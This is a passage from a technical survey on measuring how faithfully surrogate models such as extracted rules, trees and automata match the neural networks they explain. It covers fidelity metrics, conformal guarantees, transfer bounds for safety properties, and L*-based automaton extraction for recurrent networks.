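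Monke and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with importance scores they calculated from their exact trees. The scores differed, and the differences grew in more complex cases. Where the right answer was known in advance, only the scores from the trees matched it. They caution that "importance" has more than one reasonable meaning and that such a comparison can favour whichever meaning the researchers prefer. A mismatch therefore does not by itself show that LIME or SHAP is wrong.

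## Measuring how closely a surrogate matches the network

Most extraction methods do not guarantee that their rules agree with the network, so a developer who wants to use the rules as evidence has to measure the agreement. Developers usually run both on the same inputs and count the matches. This is easy because they only need to be able to query the network and don't need to know the correct answers. But the overall count can be high even when the rules and the network differ greatly on the inputs that matter most for safety.

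### Scores and formulas

The most common measure of fidelity is the agreement rate defined earlier, $A = P(g(X) = f(X))$, where $f$ is the network, $g$ is the surrogate and $X$ is an input from a stated distribution.

Agreement within a class $c$, also called recall, considers only the inputs that the network puts in that class:

$$R_c = P(g(X) = c \mid f(X) = c).$$

*Unifying VXAI* notes that some researchers compute fidelity separately for each class when class sizes differ greatly, defining the classes by either the true labels or the network's outputs. A claim about what the network does requires classes defined by the network's outputs. For a single rule, the review also lists precision, or how often the network gives the rule's answer when the rule's condition holds. Precision is the score closest to a claim such as "the network never predicts readiness for a patient whose sedation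 score is below −2", which requires a precision of exactly 100%.

Two models can agree often by luck if both usually give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}, \qquad A_0 = \sum_c P(f(X) = c)\,P(g(X) = c).$$

Here $A_0$ is the agreement rate of two models that give each answer as often as $f$ and $g$ do, but independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The astronomy paper *Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation* (2026) uses the formula to compare a classifier with the true labels. The same formula measures fidelity when the network's outputs replace the labels.

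If both models return probabilities, one can average the squared difference between them:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[(g(X) - f(X))^2\right].$$

The squared error between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities can rank surrogates differently from the agreement rate. With a cut-off of 0.5, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a disagreement, although their squared difference is only 0.0004. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count as an agreement, although their squared difference is about 0.23. The agreement rate is suitable when a system acts only on the final decision, and the squared error when it uses the probability.

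Finally, coverage is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, call it completeness. They calculate fidelity by dividing the number of agreements by the total number of inputs, so an input that no rule covers lowers fidelity. On one bank-marketing dataset, an extractor called REFNE produced nine rules with a coverage of 1% and a fidelity of 1%. A reader needs both figures to see that the rules applied to very few inputs but agreed with the network on almost all of them.

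For the braking network and its simple tree, simple geometry gives all of these scores. Suppose the readings are spread evenly over the square from 0 to 3, which has an area of 9. The triangle where the two disagree has an area of 1/2, or 1/18 of the square. The network brakes on an area of 5.5 and the tree on an area of 5, all of it inside the network's braking region. Chance agreement is

$$A_0 = \tfrac{11}{18}\cdot\tfrac{10}{18} + \tfrac{7}{18}\cdot\tfrac{8}{18} \approx 0.512.$$

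| Score | Braking tree |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 17/18, or 94.4% |
| Agreement where the network brakes | 10/11, or 90.9% |
| Agreement where the network does not brake | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.886 |
| Squared error (counting braking as 1 and not braking as 0) | 1/18, or 0.056 |
| Coverage | 100% |

The tree's only errors are on inputs where the network brakes and the tree does not. The network therefore brakes whenever the tree does, which is the relevant claim if the hazard is a failure to brake. If the hazard is unnecessary braking, the tree understates how often it could happen. The agreement rate is 94.4% for both hazards.

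### The distribution behind a score

Every one of these scores belongs to a distribution of inputs. Burger makes this explicit by treating fidelity as agreement under a specified evaluation distribution $\mu$, which need not be the one used to fit the surrogate. If one divides the inputs into regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$, the overall squared error is a weighted average,

$$D_\mu = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\, D_{\mu(\cdot \mid A_k)},$$

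where $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of inputs in region $A_k$, and the other factor is the error within it. For the braking tree, all of the error lies in the middle square, where both readings are between 1 and 2. That square holds 1/9 of the inputs, and the tree is wrong on half of it, so the overall error is 1/18. A vehicle whose readings are always in the middle square would see a fidelity of 50%. With readings always below 1, fidelity would be 100%. Neither the tree nor the network has changed.

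Burger measured this effect on surrogates for single decisions. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units and separated two classes of points in a plane. For each of 50 points close to the network's decision boundary, Burger fitted a simple surrogate to randomly shifted copies of the point and scored it on fresh copies. The mean squared error was 0.0536 over all the fresh copies but 0.1094 on those nearest the point. Only 4.3% of the copies were that near, so the overall score mostly reflected inputs some way from the decision that the surrogate was meant to explain.

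The test inputs may also be impossible, in which case the fidelity score is correct only for inputs that the model will never receive. In another experiment, Burger added random noise to records from a US income survey. About 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, mostly because capital gains or losses came out negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. LIME's own generator, which Burger tested on a different set of features, broke such constraints only 0.2% of the time, so the problem depends on both the data and the method.

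To judge whether an error is small, Burger compares the surrogate with a simple reference forecast $r$. The result is called Target-Model Skill:

$$\mathrm{TMS} = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g, f)}{D_\mu(r, f)}.$$

A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the network exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative skill means it does worse. If the reference for the braking network always forecasts braking with probability 11/18, its squared error is 0.238 and the tree's skill is 0.77. In the experiment on points in a plane, the surrogates had an average skill of 0.74 on all the copies but only 0.26 on the nearest ones.

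### A dangerous command once in 1,000 inputs

Suppose a network gives a dangerous command on one input in 1,000, and a surrogate always gives the safe answer. The two agree on 99.9% of inputs, but recall on the dangerous class is zero because the surrogate misses every case. Kappa is also zero, because the network gives the safe answer 99.9% of the time, so chance agreement with the surrogate is 99.9% too. Against a reference that always forecasts a 0.1% probability of danger, Target-Model Skill is slightly below zero. The surrogate contains no information about when the network is dangerous, and anyone who read it would conclude that the network never gives the dangerous command.

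A second surrogate might give the dangerous command on every input where the network does, and also on four others in each 1,000. Its agreement rate is lower, at 99.6%, but its recall is 100% and its kappa is 0.33. It is far more useful for a safety argument because its false alarms only take time to check, yet choosing by agreement rate would select the first surrogate.

A test on random inputs may not reveal the problem. The probability that the network gives no dangerous command on 1,000 random inputs is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case the first surrogate has 100% agreement, and recall and kappa are undefined because both formulas divide zero by zero. The developer therefore has to find inputs on which the network gives the command and report agreement on them separately. At 99.9% agreement, the surrogate can miss the command on up to one input in 1,000, which may be far too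 many for a serious hazard.

A surrogate that always gives the same answer can score almost as high on fidelity as one with thousands of rules. This happened in Vilone and Longo's experiments, which trained networks with two hidden layers on 15 public datasets, applied five pedagogical rule extractors to each network, and scored the results on eight metrics. One dataset recorded whether credit-card customers in Taiwan failed to repay their debts. For this dataset, an extractor called RxREN returned a single rule that predicted the same outcome for every customer. Its fidelity was 92.5% because the network gave that answer 92.5% of the time. Its kappa, which was not one of the eight metrics, would be zero. Another extractor, C4.5Rule-PANE, produced 2,885 rules with an average of 15 conditions each, and its fidelity was 94.2%, only 1.7 percentage points higher.

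One of the eight metrics, the fraction of classes that at least one rule names, did expose the problem. The others were coverage, accuracy, fidelity, robustness to small changes in the input, the number of rules, their average length and the overlap between them. Vilone and Longo ranked the extractors on all eight together and found that none was consistently best, but this result depends on giving short rules the same importance as faithful ones. On fidelity alone, C4.5Rule-PANE scored highest on all 15 datasets. However, it needed up to 150,534 rules, and on a chess dataset its 24,769 rules agreed with the network only 33% of the time. TREPAN, again with its tree size limited to 15, had fidelities between 15% and 99%.

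### Fidelity and success at the task

A surrogate can score well on the network's whole operating distribution and still miss what the network learned. Eshbaugh fitted the best linear surrogate $g$ to networks that predict quantities, and measured fidelity with a "linearity score",

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(X) - g(X))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}.$$

This is Target-Model Skill with the network's average output as the reference. A score of 1 means the network behaves exactly like a linear formula.

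On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.92. Eshbaugh found that the network explained 87% of the variation in the true costs, a linear model trained directly on the data explained 78%, and the surrogate explained 67%. So the 8% of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed included the network's entire advantage over the linear model.

Oddly, the surrogate did worse than the other linear model. If a network predicted the average cost for every kind of customer exactly, the best linear approximation to the network would also be the best linear model of the data. The drop from 78% to 67% must therefore come from the network's own errors or from fitting to limited data, and Eshbaugh gives no error bars for it. The more general point does not depend on this drop, since even the better linear model did much worse than the network.

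Eshbaugh's other main experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network only on districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it on the poorest and richest tenths as well.

| Districts | Fidelity of the surrogate | Network's error | Surrogate's error minus network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | +0.199 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | +0.128 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | −0.086 |

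In the richest districts, the network's error nearly doubled while fidelity stayed the same, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. In the poorest districts, fidelity fell by more than half, although the network was nearly as accurate as before. An engineer monitoring fidelity in service would have raised an alarm about the poorest districts and missed the increased error in the richest.

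### Comparing reasons as well as outputs

The scores so far all compare outputs. Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, object that a surrogate can score perfectly by making the same predictions as the network for completely different reasons. Their metric, ShapGAP, computes SHAP scores for both models on the same inputs and measures how far apart the scores are. They tested it on healthcare and finance data, and report that models with high accuracy can still have unfaithful explanations. The German artificial intelligence research centre DFKI lists the general idea as "internal fidelity" in its catalogue of explanation metrics. The catalogue also includes a simpler version, which counts how many of the most important features the two models share.

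In the hospital example, the network uses the ventilator mode and the extracted rule uses sedation, but they agree on every record. If SHAP replaces missing features with fixed baseline values, it gives all the credit to the mode in the network and to sedation in the rule, so ShapGAP is large. But some versions of SHAP fill in missing features with values that usually occur alongside the known ones. Sedation and mode always occur together in these records, so each would get half the credit in both models, and ShapGAP would be zero. A safety case might not mention how SHAP filled in missing features, though this determines whether ShapGAP detects the difference.

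SHAP has other weaknesses as a stand-in for reasons. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva report in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that for some models even exactly computed scores mislead about which features have more influence. The scores can also be identical whether or not one sensor alone would trigger braking, as in the braking network example. A small ShapGAP is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate is faithful, though a large one is a good reason to investigate it.

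Surrogates can also match a model's outputs about equally well and still contradict each other. Burger fitted LIME surrogates to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, for 250 people in the income survey. Shuffling each feature separately before the fit changed which feature ranked as most important in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8.0% when Burger only drew a new sample. The squared error rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066. Two engineers could therefore report similar fidelity for the same decision but give different main reasons for it.

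Comparing the internals of two models does not always help either. Chlenski and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each part of the text. Attention patterns matched closely among the five models whose internals they could inspect, with a median squared correlation of 0.90. But attention in one model predicted almost nothing about how deleting a sentence affected another, with a median of 0.005 or less. Attention was the more stable of the two measurements and required full access to the models, but it had hardly any connection with what drove the answers.

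### Guarantees for single inputs

An average says little about the input at hand. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past errors into a guarantee about the next one. Suppose a developer wants to limit the gap $|g(X) - f(X)|$ between the probabilities from a surrogate and a network:

1. Set aside $n$ inputs that played no part in fitting the surrogate, and compute the gap on each.
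2. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest gap, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
3. For a new input, the gap is at most $q$ with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

With 99 inputs and an error rate of 10%, $q$ is the 90th smallest gap. The method works because the new gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This requires the new input to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the inputs is equally likely. The guarantee holds for any network and any surrogate.

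*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses this method to select parts of an image sufficient to reproduce the classifier's answer, at a confidence level the user sets. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) extends it to the fidelity of explanations and their stability under small changes. The paper constructs a sound model and a compromised one with identical accuracy, calibration and coverage. Only the explanation certificate distinguishes them before deployment. The guarantee still holds when the inputs change in a limited, known way. No such guarantee can hold far outside those limits, and the system abstains there.

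These guarantees are also averages over all the inputs that might come next. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 99% of inputs can satisfy a 99% guarantee and still be wrong about every dangerous command, if such commands are rare enough. A developer can apply the method to each class separately, but then needs plenty of examples of the dangerous class.

*Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) estimates agreement with the network separately for each leaf, or end of a branch, of an extracted tree. The basic method is to set aside some inputs and count the $n$ that reach a leaf and the $k$ of these on which the tree and the network agree. The tree and the network will either agree or disagree on a new input that reaches the leaf, so the updated agreement rate will be $(k+1)/(n+1)$ or $k/(n+1)$, and these two rates form an interval. If they agree on all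 of 19 inputs, the interval runs from 0.95 to 1. The paper uses a refinement called Venn-Abers prediction, which can pool leaves with similar scores.

In one case study, a network with 91,456 weights and constants predicted whether a molecule blocks an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. For molecules with a low value on a single solubility measure, which formed one leaf of the extracted tree, the tree predicted no blocking, with a fidelity between 0.961 and 1. In another leaf the interval was 0.451 to 0.656, so the tree matched the network little better than chance. A developer could use the tree as evidence about the first group of molecules and make no claim about the second.

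Calibration matters because the fidelity estimates in the leaves of ordinary extracted trees tend to be too high. Johansson and colleagues found that, across 25 public datasets, these estimates were six percentage points too high on average and 19 points too high in the worst case. After calibration, the average error was below one point. The interval for a leaf describes the inputs that share it as a group, so Johansson and colleagues go too far when they say that a user would then know "exactly" how well the tree approximates the network for every instance. An interval of 0.961 to 1, for example, doesn't show which few molecules in the group the tree and the network disagree on.

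### Comparing the margin with the error

In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a condition involving no probabilities guarantees that the network and the surrogate choose the same action. Suppose each model scores every possible action and chooses the one with the highest score. The two choices match on a given input if no action's score differs between the models by more than $\varepsilon$ and the surrogate's top action leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the network scores that action $\varepsilon$ lower and the runner-up $\varepsilon$ higher, which reduces the lead by $2\varepsilon$ but leaves it positive.

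In one example, a network chose between a low, a medium and a high bid in an electricity market. It scored them 13.91, 7.35 and −2.36, while the surrogate scored them 14.06, 6.07 and −2.60. The largest difference is 1.29, for the medium bid. The surrogate's score for the low bid is 7.99 above its next highest score. This is more than twice 1.29, so the condition is met, which guarantees that the network and the surrogate choose the same bid.

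Yan and colleagues tested the condition on three tasks.

| Task | Overall agreement | Inputs certified | Agreement on uncertified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bidding | 99.2% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Approval decisions from income data | 98.3% | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| Credit decisions | 95.3% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

The surrogate matched the network on every certified input, as the proof requires. It also matched on most uncertified inputs, so failing the condition is a reason to check an input, not evidence that the two disagree. However, these results overstate how closely surrogates generally match their networks. The networks were small, and the surrogate reused the network's last hidden layer and refitted only the final step, which made it far closer to the network than a set of rules about the inputs would be.

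Another problem with using the certificate as evidence is that $\varepsilon$ was the actual difference between the scores in these experiments, and calculating it requires running the network on the input. Someone who has done that already knows which action the network chooses and can compare it directly with the surrogate's choice. The condition becomes useful if a developer can prove a limit on $\varepsilon$ for a whole region without running the network on every input in it. For example, if the scores never differ by more than 0.3 in some region, the surrogate predicts the network's choice correctly wherever its own lead is above 0.6.

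A surrogate can make the same choice as the network for different reasons. On the bidding task, Yan and colleagues also compared the network with a separate rule that chose bids based on what had worked in similar past cases. The two chose the same bid 95.9% of the time, but their scores for the high bid had a correlation of only 0.112.

### Four tests for models of tables

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these measures into a single standard. A tabular foundation model is a large pre-trained network that reads a table in which some rows have labels and predicts the labels of the rest, without further training. The study proposes a short rule for how each of three such models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, gets from its internal representations to an answer. The rule for TabPFNv2 and Mitra is a vote among the labelled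 rows, weighted by the attention each row receives at layer 9. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the internal representations of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the new row.

Biloš and colleagues call such a rule a faithful surrogate if it passes four tests:

- its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's;
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's;
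- Cohen's kappa between its answers and the model's is at least 0.8;
- it still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components named in the rule.

The intervention test guards against a rule that matches the model's outputs even though the model relies on something else. The table gives the published results.

| Model and task | Correlation | Accuracy | Kappa | Intervention |
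|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, few classes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| TabPFNv2, ten classes | fail | borderline | borderline | pass |
| TabPFNv2, predicting quantities | pass | pass | does not apply | pass |
| TabICLv2, classes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| TabICLv2, predicting quantities | fail | fail | does not apply | pass |
| Mitra, classes | pass | borderline (4.5 points) | pass | pass |

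The paper reports that the rules meet the joint standard on 40 of 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and 43 of 49 for TabICLv2, but its appendix gives the same counts for the correlation and accuracy tests alone. Across all 49 datasets, the vote was right 80.4% of the time and TabPFNv2 was right 85.4% of the time. This 5-point gap is wider than the one that made Mitra's rule fail, so the vote meets the accuracy test only on tables with few classes.

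The reported interventions are also weaker than the test requires. To check the vote, Biloš and colleagues made the attention at layer 9 uniform, and TabPFNv2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what it would get by always predicting the most common class. This shows that the model needs the component named in the rule, but the test as written is whether that component is enough once the others are disabled. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that later parts of the network may still contribute when there are many classes.

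The rules also don't preserve the models' confidence estimates. TabICLv2's predicted probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, whereas those from its rule were off by 46. A monitor that used the rule to judge when the model was unsure would be badly wrong, even though the rule and the model gave the same label 92% of the time.

Still, the study gives a reason to test more than agreement. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 gave the same label 93.4% of the time, while TabPFNv2 agreed with its own rule only 87.4% of the time. Judged by agreement alone, TabICLv2 would be a better surrogate for TabPFNv2 than the rule, even though the two networks work in different ways. When Biloš and colleagues applied TabICLv2's rule to TabPFNv2's internal representations, accuracy was 33 points below TabPFNv2's own.

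They also used the rules to predict how the models would fail. If TabPFNv2 works by a vote among similar rows, false labels on the most central rows should reduce its accuracy, which fell by 3.7 points. If TabICLv2 depends on distances to class averages, replacing each number with its rank in the column should reduce its accuracy, which fell by 10.1 points. Both predictions were correct, but the attacks barely distinguish one rule from the other, because the false labels also reduced TabICLv2's accuracy by 3.3 points and the ranks reduced TabPFNv2's by 8.0.

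## What a property checked on a surrogate says about the network

Once a developer has measured how often a surrogate and a network disagree, a property that holds for the surrogate limits how often the network can violate it. For example, if an extracted tree never brakes when both hazard readings are at most 2, the network can break that rule only where it disagrees with the tree, so the disagreement rate is an upper limit on how often it does. This argument is sound only for inputs like those in the test. Checking the network's own outputs on the same inputs usually gives a limit at least as low. Surrogates are more useful for finding faults and for covering many properties with one sample.

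### The transfer bound

A property here is a condition on an input and the output for that input, such as "if both readings are at most 2, do not brake". Suppose the network violates the property on some input. If the surrogate gives the same output there, it violates the property too. Otherwise the two disagree. Every violation by the network is therefore also a violation by the surrogate or a disagreement, and so

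$$P(f \text{ violates}) \;\le\; P(g \text{ violates}) + P(f(X) \neq g(X)),$$

where all three probabilities refer to the same distribution of inputs. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove the case in which the surrogate never violates the property, for networks that accept or reject sequences. The first term on the right is then zero, and only the disagreement rate remains.

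The braking tree never brakes when both readings are at most 2. With readings spread evenly over the square from 0 to 3, the tree disagrees with the network on 1/18 of inputs, so the network violates this rule on at most 1/18 of inputs. The true figure is exactly 1/18, because both readings are at most 2 throughout the triangle where the tree and network disagree, and the network brakes everywhere in it. No general argument from the tree's violation rate (zero) and the disagreement rate alone could therefore give a smaller upper bound.

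For other properties the bound is loose. Suppose the vehicle must brake whenever both readings exceed 1 and their sum exceeds 3. The network always brakes in these cases, but the tree fails to brake in the triangle where the two disagree. Adding the tree's violation rate of 1/18 to the disagreement rate of 1/18 gives an upper bound of 1/9 on the network's violation rate, which is actually zero.

These rates are shares of all inputs, but many safety claims are about one situation. Dividing a rate by the share of inputs that belong to the situation gives the limit for that situation. Both readings are at most 2 on 4/9 of the square, so the network brakes on 1/8 of inputs in that region. The limit is much weaker for rare situations. If a surrogate for the ventilator network disagrees with it on one patient in 10,000, and one patient in 200 is heavily sedated, the network could break a rule about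 heavily sedated patients for one in 50 of them, even if the surrogate always follows it.

The bound also requires that the property concern one input at a time. A property such as "a small change in the readings never changes the decision" compares the outputs for two inputs, so the surrogate has to match the network on both. If the claim covers every input near a given one, agreement at the given input is not enough.

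### How many tests a low rate needs

The developer has to estimate the disagreement rate by running both models on a sample. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a disagreement, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about $3/n$. A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 tests, and 1 in 10 million takes 30 million. For 99% confidence, the limit is $4.6/n$. A single disagreement raises the 95% limit to $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$.

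At 1,000 inputs a second, running a small network 30 million times takes a little over eight hours. Collecting 30 million independent inputs from the operating distribution is much harder, because successive readings from one journey are nearly identical. A simulator can produce as many inputs as the developer wants, but the limit then applies to the simulator's distribution.

The developer must also settle on the surrogate before drawing the sample. If the developer then repairs the surrogate because of disagreements, the repaired version needs a fresh sample, since it will do well on the inputs used to correct it.

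### Testing the network directly

To count disagreements, the developer runs the network on all $n$ inputs, and could check the property on each output at the same time. If the surrogate never violates the property, every violation by the network is also a disagreement. Violations in the sample therefore can't outnumber disagreements, so the upper limit on the network's violation rate calculated directly from violations is never higher than the one obtained through the surrogate.

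The network's violation rate can be far lower than the limit obtained through the tree. For example, both the tree and the network satisfy the property that the vehicle never brakes when both readings are at most 1. In 18,000 random tests, they would disagree about 1,000 times, so the limit obtained through the tree would stay above 1 in 18 however long the testing went on. Testing the network directly would find no violations, which gives a limit of 1 in 6,000.

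Developers therefore can't use a surrogate to avoid the 30 million tests. Only an argument that covers all inputs at once, such as a proof about the network itself, can replace them. But a surrogate can still add to what a sample of that size shows.

A single measurement of agreement between the surrogate and the network covers many properties. If the two agree on all $n$ inputs, the limit of $3/n$ applies to every property that the surrogate satisfies, including ones the developer thinks of later. Direct tests of 1,000 properties need a correction, because each property has its own chance of passing by luck. The usual one divides the 5% among the properties, which raises each limit from $3/n$ to $9.9/n$.

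A surrogate can also give a tighter limit than direct testing when it violates the property at a known and fairly high rate. Suppose an analyst calculates that a surrogate raises a false alarm on exactly 10% of inputs, and the surrogate agrees with the network on all of 10,000 tests. The network's false-alarm rate is then at most 10.03%, with 95% confidence. Counting the network's own false alarms in the same tests would give a limit of about 10.5%, because the count varies by chance. This doesn't help with claims that something never happens, because the rates are then close to zero.

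Some properties are hard to check on an individual output. Checking whether a diagnosis is correct requires knowing the patient's actual condition, which may be difficult to determine, while checking whether two models agree only requires comparing their diagnoses.

### When the inputs change

All of these limits apply to the distribution that the test inputs came from. If no kind of input is more than $c$ times as common in service as in testing, the disagreement rate can rise by at most a factor of $c$. For a vehicle whose readings always lie between 1 and 2, $c$ is 9, so the limit of 1/18 becomes 1/2, which is how often the network brakes against the rule in that range.

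If a situation never occurred in testing, $c$ is infinite and the tests put no upper limit on the violation rate in that situation. Even a rare untested situation can therefore rule out a claim of a very low overall rate. If one service input in 1,000 comes from such a situation, the network might be wrong every time it arises, so the developer cannot claim a violation rate below about 1 in 1,000, even after 30 million tests without a violation.

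Mayr and colleagues report a case where the result depended on the choice of inputs. They trained a network to separate normal from abnormal activity logs of a distributed file system. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, it never classified an abnormal log as normal. They then checked the rule that the network must not classify a log as normal if it contains any of 12 symbols that had appeared only in abnormal logs. This check used generated sequences instead of recorded logs, and every run found violations, on average within six seconds. The test-set results were accurate for recorded logs but had not revealed these violations.

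### Learning an automaton from queries

Much of the work on transferring properties concerns recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it moves between a fixed number of states and accepts or rejects the sequence according to the state it ends in. Because the number of states is fixed, a program called a model checker can establish whether a property holds for sequences of every length, whereas a test set can cover only some of them.

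Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a sequence on which it is wrong.

Mayr and colleagues give the example of a target that accepts only repetitions of $ab$, including the empty sequence. One can read $a$ as opening a valve and $b$ as closing it. L* first queries the empty sequence, which the target accepts, and $a$ and $b$, which it rejects. These results suggest two states, one accepting and one rejecting. After querying $aa$ and $ab$, L* proposes an automaton that treats $a$ and $b$ alike, because the target rejects both. Since this automaton accepts $ab$, it also accepts $bb$, which the target rejects.

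Given $bb$ as a counterexample, L* adds $b$ and $bb$ to its table and finds that $a$ and $b$ cannot share a state, because $ab$ is accepted but $bb$ is not. It adds a column to record this.

| Sequence so far | Accepted as it stands | Accepted after one more $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| $a$ | no | yes |
| $b$ | no | no |
| $bb$ | no | no |

The table now has three different rows, which become three states: valve closed, valve open, and error. This automaton is correct. If every answer is right and some finite automaton matches the target, L* always finds the smallest one that does.

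A network can answer membership queries, but nobody can answer an equivalence query about it with certainty. Mayr and colleagues replace the equivalence query with a random test. In round $i$, they compare the network and the proposed automaton on

$$\left\lceil \frac{i}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

sequences, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable disagreement rate and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of error. With both at 1%, that is 530 sequences in the first round and about 5,300 in the tenth. The tests have to grow because each round gives a bad automaton another chance to pass by luck.

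There may also be no finite automaton that matches the network. For example, recognising correctly nested brackets of any depth requires counting without limit, which an automaton with a fixed number of states can't do. If a network had learned this, L* would keep adding states to imitate it, so Mayr and colleagues cap the number of states and the length of the queries. The learner may then return an automaton that failed its last test, in which case the limit on the disagreement rate is correspondingly weaker.

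They also compared this kind of extraction with a more direct check, in which L* learns the set of forbidden sequences that the network accepts instead of learning the network. If the learner proposes the empty set and the random test finds no violation, the result has the same limit as a surrogate that satisfies the property. If the learner proposes any other set, the network has already accepted a forbidden sequence.

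In one comparison, the network had learned the behaviour of a cruise controller, and the rule was that no brake event may occur before a "gas" or "acc" event. The direct check found no violation in any run. Runs with the largest tests, about 67,000 sequences, took half a second on average. Extraction produced seven automata. All seven exceeded the cap on states, and five broke the rule. At the strictest setting, every extraction ran out of time after 200 seconds. Mayr and colleagues then generated 2 million sequences and found none on which the network broke the rule in the way the automata did. An analyst with only the automata would probably have reported a fault that the network doesn't have.

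The direct check also finds real faults. For an online shop, Mayr and colleagues planted forbidden sequences in the training data, such as a purchase with an empty basket, and trained the network until it made no errors on 16,000 test sequences. The check found that the network had learned both faults.

### States that are not in the network

A decompositional method can instead build an automaton from the network's hidden states. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, describe the usual procedure:

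1. Run the network on many sequences and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group similar hidden states into clusters, and treat each cluster as one state of the automaton.
3. Count how often each symbol leads from one cluster to another, and keep the more frequent transitions.
4. Merge states that make no difference to the output.

Dropping infrequent transitions makes the diagram cleaner, but a safety engineer may need exactly those transitions.

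Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) raised a more basic objection to treating clusters of hidden states as the states of an automaton. Two situations count as the same automaton state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and hidden states that are close together don't always do so. Kolen constructed a network with three state units that outputs A or B depending on whether the first unit is negative, and started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, the points were still close together. Their outputs first differed at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth the points had spread across the full range of states that the network reaches. A clustering method would have put all 1,000 starting points into one state despite their different futures, and smaller clusters would only have delayed the split.

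All of Kolen's starting points gave the same outputs for the first six steps, so an automaton that merged them into one state would match the network on every test of that length but fail on longer ones.

Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. At regular intervals, an observer records whether the dot is in the left half ($l$) or the right half ($r$). The record consists of runs of $r$ followed by runs of $l$, whose lengths differ by at most one. The runs can have any length, depending on the wheel's speed, so describing the pattern across all speeds takes a grammar that can match one count against another. If the observer instead divides the view into left, centre and right, there are three runs to match, which takes a still more powerful grammar. The wheel turns the same way in both cases, so the apparent complexity comes from how the observer divides the view. Kolen concludes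 that a researcher who finds a finite automaton in a network may likewise have introduced it by choosing the clusters.

Wang and colleagues report that extraction by clustering is "very insensitive" to the initial condition of the hidden layer. However, they tested it on seven standard languages that finite automata can recognise, so a network that had learned its task well would behave like an automaton. Their result doesn't establish whether the same holds for a network that behaves like Kolen's.

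Kolen's objection does not affect the transfer bound, because the bound depends only on measured agreement between outputs, not on whether the automaton's states exist in the network. But given the objection, reading the automaton as a description of how the network works requires further evidence. Kolen makes an exception for engineers who train a network only to obtain an automaton and then discard the network, since its internal workings no longer matter.

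### Three methods on 138 specifications

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) contains a large comparison of direct testing with two ways of using an automaton. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues published an extended version in 2022, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*.

One experiment trained 30 networks, each to imitate a different random automaton with up to 30 states and five input symbols. A network had to be right on more than 95% of its training sequences to be included. Each network had up to five specifications, and each specification was made by turning some of the original automaton's rejecting states into accepting ones. Each specification therefore permits everything the original automaton accepts, and more. Perfectly trained networks would satisfy all 138 specifications, so any violation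 is an error in what a network learned.

Each of the three methods had ten minutes per specification:

- Statistical model checking runs the network on random sequences and checks each output against the specification.
- Extraction followed by model checking learns an automaton first, then checks the automaton.
- Property-directed verification combines the two. Each time L* proposes an automaton, a model checker compares it with the specification. If the automaton breaks the specification, the program runs the network on the offending sequence. The network either breaks the specification too, which is a genuine fault, or behaves correctly, in which case L* uses the sequence to correct the automaton. If the automaton satisfies the specification, a random test looks for sequences that the network accepts and the automaton rejects.

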